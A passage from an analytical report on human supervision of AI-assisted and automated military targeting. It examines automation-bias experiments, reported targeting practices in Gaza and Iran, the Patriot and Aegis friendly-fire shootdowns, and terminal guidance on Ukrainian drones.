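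Individual review of decisions quickly becomes impossible as vehicles are added. Suppose each vehicle makes a decision worth checking every ten minutes, and a careful check takes 30 seconds. An operator who spends 70% of each hour on these checks can review 84 decisions an hour.

| Vehicles | Decisions per hour | Share the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | All |
| 14 | 84 | All |
| 50 | 300 | 28% |
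| 100 | 600 | 14% |

With 100 vehicles, 86% of these decisions would go unreviewed. Under management by consent, much of the swarm would sit idle. Under management by exception, the commander would nominally be on the loop but would be out of the loop for most of the swarm's actions.

Group orders avoid the delay because the person judges the overall task rather than each robot's actions. A commander who sends 20 robots to search a building decides whether the search is a good idea, but the robots then make many smaller decisions that the commander may never see. This may be acceptable for choosing routes or swapping batteries, but it is harder to accept for choosing whom to attack, especially if the commander gave the order before anyone knew who was inside.

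A person could still make the gravest decisions for a large swarm if those decisions were rare. If 100 vehicles sent a total of only five requests an hour for permission to fire, a commander could spend two minutes on each and be busy for ten minutes of the hour. But vehicles that enter a defended area together are likely to find targets together. If all five requests arrived at once, the last would wait eight minutes before the commander looked at it, and by then the target might have moved or destroyed the vehicle.

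## How soldiers respond to machine targeting advice

When attacks are rare, a commander may have time to consider each one, but this protects people only if the commander is able and willing to refuse. Armed forces that use AI to recommend targets stress that a person still decides. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the American admiral Brad Cooper's promise that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Critics worry that the person will simply agree with the machine.

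An officer's approval rate doesn't show how well the officer catches a system's mistakes. Suppose a system recommends 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. One officer studies the evidence and rejects those 10. Another rejects 10 at random, which on average stops only one wrong strike. Both have approved 90% of the recommendations. To measure how well each officer catches mistakes, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong.

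### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and asked participants whether they would approve possible strikes based on intelligence from either the software or human analysts. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, officers might defer to AI because it seems objective, or they might prefer human analysts because they worry about the software's limits and about who is accountable for its mistakes.

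Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from a person than from a machine, especially when they expected heavy collateral damage. More detailed information narrowed the gap. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the paper's abstract, which describes algorithm aversion as reduced. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that the extra detail "eliminated" the gap. Both descriptions could be fair if the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

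Neither account gives the size of the original gap, so it is unclear how strongly participants resisted machine advice. If they approved 60% of strikes recommended by people and 40% of those recommended by software, they were much less willing to act on the software's advice. If the figures were 95% and 90%, they still preferred human advice, and the difference would probably be statistically significant in a sample this large, but they rejected few of the software's recommendations.

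This also limits the finding of no automation bias. The comparison shows that participants did not defer more to the software than to a human analyst, but they could have trusted both too much. Lower approval also does not necessarily mean better decisions, because participants might have rejected good and bad recommendations alike.

Officers may reasonably want more evidence from software than from a human analyst before a strike that could kill many civilians, since they can ask the analyst to explain how they reached a conclusion. The lower approval rate is a mistake only if the software's advice was as good as the analyst's. For the same reason, it's hard to say whether closing the gap was an improvement. Detail helps if it lets an officer spot a weak case, but it could also make a weak case look convincing. A good test would give officers equally detailed arguments for right and wrong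 targets, then count how many of each they approved.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) did include wrong advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 study of 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In that study, automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

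Participants decided from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly obscured and they had either 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these rounds, a supposed team member then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. Kahn and colleagues described this adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. They also randomised whether the advice was right, with equal numbers of right and wrong versions.

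| Share of answers changed after advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Advice from AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians. By either set of figures, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians.

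Cadets followed the adviser described as tested almost twice as often as the one described as untested (p < 0.001), while the description made no significant difference to this group of civilians. Whether the adviser was a machine made no significant difference to either group. The Israeli participants, by contrast, preferred human advice, and the higher stakes might explain why. Their preference was strongest when many civilians were at risk, whereas nobody is killed if a cadet mislabels an aircraft on a screen.

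Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to claims about testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible given what the researchers had told the cadets, but the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so believing the description did not help them get more answers right. An army whose officers respond strongly to such claims should make sure they are true.

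The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds (20 of 516), compared with 9.0% for civilians (143 of 1,592). These totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, so automation bias was impossible. In a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

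Those figures may understate the problem because they include participants who had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not be misled by advice that agreed with it. If participants were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets gave up a correct answer roughly 10% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and civilians did so roughly 35% of the time.

The results for algorithm aversion are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues report rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, and conclude that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The cadet rate represents 229 cases of "aversion" in 516 rounds. But if the advice was correct in about half of those rounds, cadets would have shown "aversion" in almost 90% of the rounds with correct advice. In most of these cases, the cadet had probably started with the right answer and kept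 it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

### Why the cadets made fewer mistakes

The cadets may have resisted bad advice because they were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians and the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to keep their own answer, so it is reasonable for them to follow an adviser who might know better, even though this counts as automation bias when the adviser is wrong.

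Kahn and colleagues tried to account for differences in skill by including practice scores in their model. Cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than civilians', and practice scores did not predict who followed it. This suggests that skill is not the whole explanation, but five practice rounds are a crude test. Someone who can identify 75% of aircraft will score 60% or less in five rounds more than a third of the time, so adjusting for the score removes only part of the effect of skill. Skilled participants also had more correct answers to abandon, which could hide a tendency to abandon each one less often.

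The three-year gap between the surveys is harder to account for. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after AI tools had become far more familiar. About 14% of the cadets correctly answered both questions in a short AI quiz, compared with 0.3% of the 9,000 people in the original study. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft does not require knowledge of AI, and that the average person's understanding of AI was still limited in 2025. Both points are plausible, but because every civilian answered in one year and every cadet in another, no statistical adjustment can fully separate the effect of military training from that of other changes between the surveys.

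The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were 72% male and all attended the same academy, while the civilians were 43% male and came from nine countries. Only 45% of the invited cadets finished the survey, for which they received a tiny amount of course credit. Those who volunteered may have been more conscientious than their classmates.

The study by Kahn and colleagues is good evidence that the West Point cadets it tested rarely followed wrong AI advice on a simple visual task. It is much weaker evidence that their training was the reason, which the researchers say they cannot prove. A more convincing study would test cadets at the start and end of their course, or give civilians enough practice to reach 77% before showing them any advice.

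### Labels that made no clear difference

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to act as gunners protecting a reconnaissance team. Each officer watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each and could shoot by clicking a mouse. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

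In some clips, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In others, someone carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. The researchers added boxes and labels to some clips to imitate software that recognises objects. Some of the labels were wrong.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the correct decision. Dobos and colleagues think participants trusted what they could see for themselves. The researchers had also warned participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have persuaded some to ignore the labels.

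But participants were not especially reliable at judging the footage by eye. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, they imply that participants who saw the clearer footage of the cabin scene decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle and about 29% when the person had a camera. The correct decision with a camera was to hold fire, so participants apparently shot most of the people carrying one. Accurate labels could have improved these decisions considerably, but they made no detectable difference.

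The Australian study could easily have missed a modest effect. For correct labels in the clearer cabin footage, the margin of error allows for a rise in accuracy from 50% to about 60%, or a fall to 40%. Software labels did help participants in the experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, but there the software saved them work by filling in an answer. The Australian labels only added text to a picture the gunner was already watching.

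The gunner could also check the label against the object in the person's hands. An officer who receives a name based on phone records and social contacts can't check it by sight. People who readily overrule software about an object in view may still accept its judgement when they lack that check, so the Australian result is weak evidence of how they would respond to systems that search intelligence files for targets.

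### Attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour

Surveys of trust in AI may not predict whether people follow its advice. The West Point cadets and the civilians had almost the same average trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. Individual trust scores also did not predict who followed wrong advice.

Some differences in opinion were not visible in the averages. Cadets were more enthusiastic than civilians about AI's benefits and also more worried about its dangers. The share of civilians who thought AI was more accurate than people was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed. The cadets' doubt is consistent with their reluctance to change their answers, but they were just as reluctant when the advice came from a person.

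Brookings' *Trust but verify* reports an experiment in which American troops' trust in working with machines depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations together. It also describes a 2017 study by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald in which troops preferred crewed aircraft to drones when friendly ground forces were under fire. Drone operators disputed that finding. General questions about trust, like the MIT studies' questions about attitudes to drones, do not capture these distinctions.

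Soldiers may also approve technologies they distrust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, argues that officers can do this and considers it a serious problem. An officer might approve a system because a superior wants it or because the alternative seems worse. Even if a survey finds widespread distrust of AI, the same people may therefore accept its recommendations.

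### Disputed approvals in Gaza

Reports from the war in Gaza suggest far less resistance to machine advice than the Israeli experiments did. One system, Lavender, gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, according to Responsible Statecraft's summary of an investigation by the magazine *+972*. The magazine's military sources said that early in the war, personnel disregarded the system's 10% false positive rate. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader of Schneier's post, mentions reports that many operators approved suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

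Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that when people approve thousands of targets, spending seconds on each, their approval is very weak evidence of who is being killed. Daniel notes that the Israeli army reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

Others describe a more careful process. According to Sharma, the Israeli military says Lavender is a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence. Tal Mimran, a legal expert who has taken part in targeting deliberations, told SIGNAL Media that a team of experts weighs the intelligence, risks and legality of an attack. Commanders may disregard the recommendations of Gospel, another Israeli system. In an account in the NZ Herald, an intelligence analyst vets recommendations before a senior officer adds them to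 the target list. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, think the reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong.

The number of targets cannot settle the dispute. Attacking 15,000 targets in 35 days means about 430 a day. If each needed half an hour of review, 22 people working ten hours a day could review them all. An army could therefore attack at this pace with careful checks or almost none, depending on how many reviewers it assigned and what it told them to look for.

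Quick approvals could result from policy rather than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues suggest that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If commanders decide that a 90% chance of being a militant is enough, an officer who approves a 90% score is following the rules. About one in ten people with that score would be mistaken targets even if the officer had no bias. The experiments measured individual judgement, so they can't rule out that quick approvals result from a policy that leaves officers little to judge.

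Israeli personnel were wary of AI in an experiment, yet the army used it to attack on a huge scale. One possible explanation is that the participants decided for themselves how much evidence was enough, whereas an officer in a real operation may have a threshold set by someone else. The reports of rapid approvals may also be exaggerated, or people may behave more cautiously when they know researchers are studying them.

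### Faster targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel used AI to select targets in their war against Iran, which began in February 2026. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that the American Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets, gave senior commanders in minutes information that once took hours or days. Admiral Cooper said AI tools could cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. In earlier exercises, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a 20-person team using Maven had matched the targeting work that 2,000 people did in 2003.

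Some of the time saved had presumably been spent moving files and comparing maps, which adds no judgement to the decision. Removing those tasks could give officers longer to think about each target. But a team a hundredth of the size has fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

Armies can choose targets in advance, so a fast attack may follow a slow review. Hvylya's *Israel gives AI more autonomy in target generation than any US commander*, citing *The Economist*, reports that Israeli planners had prepared a bank of thousands of Iranian targets with suitable munitions assigned to each. Planners could have checked those targets without time pressure. The danger with a target bank is that the facts about a target can change between the check and the attack.

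*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, 2026) described a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, although the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. An officer who carefully reads outdated information on a screen can still approve the wrong target. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that software has already framed the decision by the time a person authorises force.

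Witnesses at a hearing in September told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Jon Lindsay, an international relations scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer, places more weight on the organisation than on the software. He wrote for Georgia Tech (2026) that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them.

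Generating recommendations faster leads to more wrong approvals even if officers check each target as well as before. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and officers stop 80% of those, 100 recommendations lead to two wrong approvals and 1,000 lead to twenty. To keep the number at two, officers would have to stop 98% of the wrong recommendations while reviewing ten times as many recommendations overall.

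Shereshevsky is more worried about attacks that break no law. Armies have traditionally left many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might find 100 targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 in a day. An officer who reviews each one properly may approve them all, because the review covers only whether each strike is lawful, not whether the whole campaign is too destructive. Shereshevsky calls this argument theoretical and says it is unclear whether armies without such systems would cause much less destruction in a bitter urban war.

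### What the experiments could not reproduce

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian task involved 12 short clips. An officer reviewing targets in a war may make similar decisions all day for weeks. People who check the first ten recommendations carefully may check the four-hundredth less carefully, and none of these results can show how quickly their attention would decline. The cadets had to identify each aircraft within seconds, but they had no other decisions waiting.

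Experience with the software could also change people's behaviour. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The advice at West Point was wrong about half the time, and an officer whose system is usually right may check it less closely. That officer may also never learn about many of the system's errors, because it can be difficult or impossible to establish who died in a strike.

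Participants in an experiment do not have to explain to a superior why they rejected a target. According to an Israeli newspaper cited by Ben Daniel, Benjamin Netanyahu learned at a cabinet meeting two days into the Gaza war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and demanded to know why it had not struck 5,000. An officer under such pressure who rejects more targets than colleagues do may expect trouble. Anger and fear could also matter, especially for people who have lost friends in the fighting.

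People under pressure sometimes reject a machine's advice. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Realistic stress could therefore increase either automation bias or algorithm aversion, so soldiers may follow machine advice more or less often in war than in experiments.

The study designs also could not capture some errors. The West Point participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not show whether they would overlook a problem because the software had not warned them about it. In a real strike, such an error could mean failing to notice a school that is missing from the database.

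Armed forces could answer many of these questions with their own records, which could show how long officers spent on each recommendation, how many they rejected and how often later evidence proved them wrong. They could also add false recommendations to ordinary shifts during exercises without telling the reviewers which ones were false. This would require more work than a survey. An army would need about 430 false recommendations per group to reliably distinguish reviewers who approve 5% of them from reviewers who approve 10%, according to the formula applied earlier to the MIT strike experiment.

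## Patriot and Aegis: human supervision in combat

Patriot and Aegis are crewed systems. Patriot is a US Army air-defence system with a crew at a control station near its radar, and Aegis is the radar and weapons-control system on many US Navy warships. Unlike someone operating a drone from a distance, their crews may be defending their own lives. But software in both systems can handle most of the work between detecting a target and firing at it, and both have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft under human supervision. They therefore provide combat evidence, which simulators cannot, of how people supervise automated weapons.

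### Patriot's two modes

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

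Patriot's designers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system built to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and misidentification is more likely. Its automatic mode was also mostly all-or-nothing, giving operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

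When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley thinks the Army came out of that war overconfident. It relied more on automatic mode while reducing the training and experience of its crews.

### A Tornado classified as a missile

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), gives the sequence of events.

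The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

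Several safeguards had failed without the crew knowing. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery could have tried a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so a descending jet could fit them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic.

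The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The American investigation found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The British summary says the crew launched the missile, but not which mode Patriot was in. It lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the software was working without its crew. Hawley blames reliance on automatic mode for both of the 2003 shootdowns. Human supervision did not save the Tornado in either case, since the crew could veto a launch in automatic mode and had to consent to one in semi-automatic mode.

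### An order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready.

On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

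The official summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), instead said that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet itself for a missile, and that the centre had ordered the launch of two interceptors. It did not explain the mistake. Hawley's account is more detailed, and Hawley worked on the Army Research Laboratory's review of the shootdowns, but it is unclear from the public record whether the officer meant to fire.

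The accounts also differ on discipline. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Central Command, which ran the war, said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both could be true if Central Command rejected the board's recommendation.

The operators became more confident because a second battery reported the same missile. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software's role in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could create false missile tracks, so the second report was weaker evidence than it would normally be. If each radar reported a false missile 1% of the time, both would be wrong together once in 10,000 times with independent errors, but once in 100 if the same interference always affected both.

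### Training crews to trust the software

Patriot's automation also protected troops. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, destroying eight and probably the ninth. The board called this a substantial success, but thought the system's largely automatic operation was a poor match for the war. It would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

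This ratio matters because when real threats are rare, a large share of alarms will be false even if the software is very accurate. Suppose the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000. Over 41,000 sorties, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. With 900 real missiles and the same four errors, fewer than 1% would be false. A crew using the same software in both cases could sensibly fire at every alarm in the second, but doing so in the first would be dangerous.

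Some later attacks have been closer to the kind automatic mode was designed for. When Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, aircraft had already left and about 44 soldiers with two Patriot batteries remained to defend the base, according to TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid*.

After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that the Army had made it harder. Training relied too much on rote drills and aimed mainly to certify people for duty, and operators moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, because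 the crew cannot correct mistakes it is unable to recognise.

Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 working paper, and one of the Army's investigators later said the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. That makes Hawley a credible witness, but one with a stake in this explanation. Hawley's essay also does not measure how much better a well-trained crew would have done.

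The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, increased oversight of decisions to fire, and taught trainees how to question a classification. But as of 2017, Hawley reported that training was not much longer than before. Similar mistakes still happened in tests when events departed from the script.

### What Aegis showed the crew of the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield. The airliner headed towards the ship and did not answer its radio warnings. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide what to do. The ship fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

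The Department of Defense's official report, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), includes a detailed endorsement by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It shows how the crew's reports differed from the facts.

| | The airliner | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired | Correct until about 15 nautical miles away, then descending |
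| IFF reply | Mode III | Mode II, with a code that Iranian F-14s used |
| Type | Airbus passenger jet | F-14 fighter |

Aegis collected accurate data, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which was still a matter for human judgement. The 1988 investigation therefore contradicts the account by Kahn and colleagues, repeated in the previous section, that the crew rejected a correct identification, so the case is not a clear example of algorithm aversion.

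The F-14 label probably came from a stray IFF signal. An operator had set the equipment to receive replies from the area around the airfield, and it stayed fixed on that area as the airliner flew away. The ship may have picked up a reply from a military aircraft still near Bandar Abbas. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room challenged the F-14 label.

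The altitude error is harder to explain. Aegis showed an aircraft's correct altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. According to *Machine Failing*, the engineer Matt Jaffe, who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems, pushed for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. His employer, RCA, which was developing Aegis, did not add one. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended looking into a display that would show "ascending" or "descending".

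*Machine Failing* also describes a reconstruction in which Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and its old number went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have got an accurate altitude for the wrong aircraft. Others think the crew misread the decreasing distance to the airliner as its altitude, or that they expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit that expectation. The first explanation puts much of the blame on the software, and the last puts it mostly on the crew.

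The altitude error may not have caused the shootdown. The captain decided to fire only 20 to 30 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft was descending. Crowe thought this report was unlikely to have decided the outcome, and that without the F-14 label the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile". Crowe was defending the Navy, and he had initially told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its usual air corridor. The investigation found both claims false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. But his argument is plausible. If a crew must assume that an unidentified aircraft is hostile, accurate data will protect the aircraft only if someone can use the data in time to show that the plane is harmless.

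### Army and Navy practice

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describe the Army's approach to Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's approach to Aegis as biased towards the human. They argue that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways, depending on their doctrine, training and certification. Aegis could also automate the sequence from tracking to firing, but on the *Vincennes* people made the identification and the captain gave the order to fire.

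| | Army and Patriot, 2003 | Navy and Aegis, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of automation | Largely automatic operation | People judged identity and ordered the shot |
| What training and organisation emphasised | Quick reactions and trust in the software | Teamwork, with the captain relying on reports from a large watch team |
| Typical danger | Accepting a false classification | Misreading or miscommunicating accurate data |

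The comparison is good evidence that a service can choose how much to rely on the same kind of automation, but weaker evidence about which choice is safer. The Patriot crews faced what looked like missiles, while the *Vincennes* crew faced what looked like an aircraft during a gun battle. The Navy's training also had weaknesses. *Machine Failing* cites a government audit which found that crews in Aegis sea tests could work out roughly when and where test threats would come from. It also cites a *Newsweek* report that one of the *Vincennes*'s tactical officers was uncomfortable with computers and used the screen to hold sticky notes.

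A more recent case shows that the Navy has not solved the problem. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which summarises the investigation, the ship's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. They also assumed that their IFF and the data link that shared aircraft positions were working properly, although both had been failing for weeks. Someone on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

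Part of the trouble was that the cruiser and the carrier had practiced together too little, having spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. The Navy's summary, in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, also cites a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough. A large team does not provide independent checks if its members share the same false belief.

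### How a veto can fail in both directions

A supervisor can fail to stop a wrong shot or can stop a right one. The first failure is likely when the supervisor's information comes from the software that made the mistake. The cadets who rarely followed bad advice about aircraft could look at the wings and tail, but a Patriot crew saw only a symbol. Studying it longer would not have shown them that the Tornado's IFF was broken. They needed a separate source, such as a list of aircraft due to return or a radio call to someone tracking those aircraft.

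The supervisor also needs to know which action starts the attack. Putting launchers on standby was meant to give commanders more control, but by Hawley's account, an order to prepare the launchers had the effect of an order to fire as a result. After that order, the attack could be stopped only by aborting an interceptor in flight, and the officer may not have realised there was a reason to do so.

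After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley says that there is often too little time to get this approval when a ballistic missile is approaching, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles. If it had, the rule could have led to more deaths than it prevented.

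Returning the decision to a person does not remove the risk of a wrong shot. The *Vincennes* fired on its captain's order, and operators in the MIT simulator who fired every weapon by hand still struck cancelled targets. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control of Patriot, which makes sense where friendly aircraft vastly outnumber missiles, but the same control could be too slow in a mass missile attack.

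### Why the incidents do not give an error rate

Published figures make it tempting to calculate how often Patriot makes a grave error, but the answer depends on what one counts.

| Count for Iraq in 2003 | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements, according to Hawley | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Engagements, according to *Machine Failing* | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| Coalition sorties, from the Defense Science Board | 2 of 41,000 | 0.005% |

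*Machine Failing* gets a higher rate than Hawley partly because it includes an incident in which a US F-16 attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft, although the battery did not fire. The rate per sortie is thousands of times lower than the rate per engagement because it includes all the flights that Patriot did not fire at. It is more relevant to a pilot assessing the risk of flying, while the rate per engagement is more relevant to a commander assessing how often a launch is a mistake.

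Two errors are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Even if the 11 engagements were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. They were not, since they came from one month of one war, and the second shootdown happened under rules that commanders had changed because of the first.

These rates don't measure how well people supervised the system, because they don't count the mistakes that people prevented. Two friendly aircraft would be lost whether Patriot misclassified ten as missiles and crews saved eight, or misclassified two and crews saved neither, but supervision would have worked 80% of the time in the first case and never in the second. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 war, but the Army has published no count of them.

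These accounts do not even give the number of Aegis engagements, so the shootdowns of 1988 and 2024 cannot show whether the Navy's approach was safer than the Army's. The two Patriot shootdowns also cannot show whether automatic mode was more dangerous than semi-automatic mode. That would require comparable engagements in each mode, and the British inquiry does not specify which mode was in use when the Tornado was lost.

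## Ukraine's drones with onboard guidance

Patriot and Aegis crews stay in contact with their weapons at least until they fire. Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose contact in the last seconds of an attack because both armies jam the radio link between pilot and drone. Ukrainian companies have therefore developed terminal guidance, onboard software that steers a drone over the last stretch to its target. Ukraine now uses it on a large scale, and soldiers, officials and manufacturers quote high hit rates. Most of these rates come from interviews and sales claims, which weakens what should be the best available evidence of how much a weapon gains in combat when software takes over one function.

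### What changes when the link fails

Most of Ukraine's strike drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers into a target by live video. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's 2025 report for the American think tank CSIS, portable jammers block the signal within about 200–300 metres of valuable equipment. Hills and buildings can also block it, and the video may arrive two or three seconds late. A lorry driving at 50 km/h moves 28 to 42 metres in that time.

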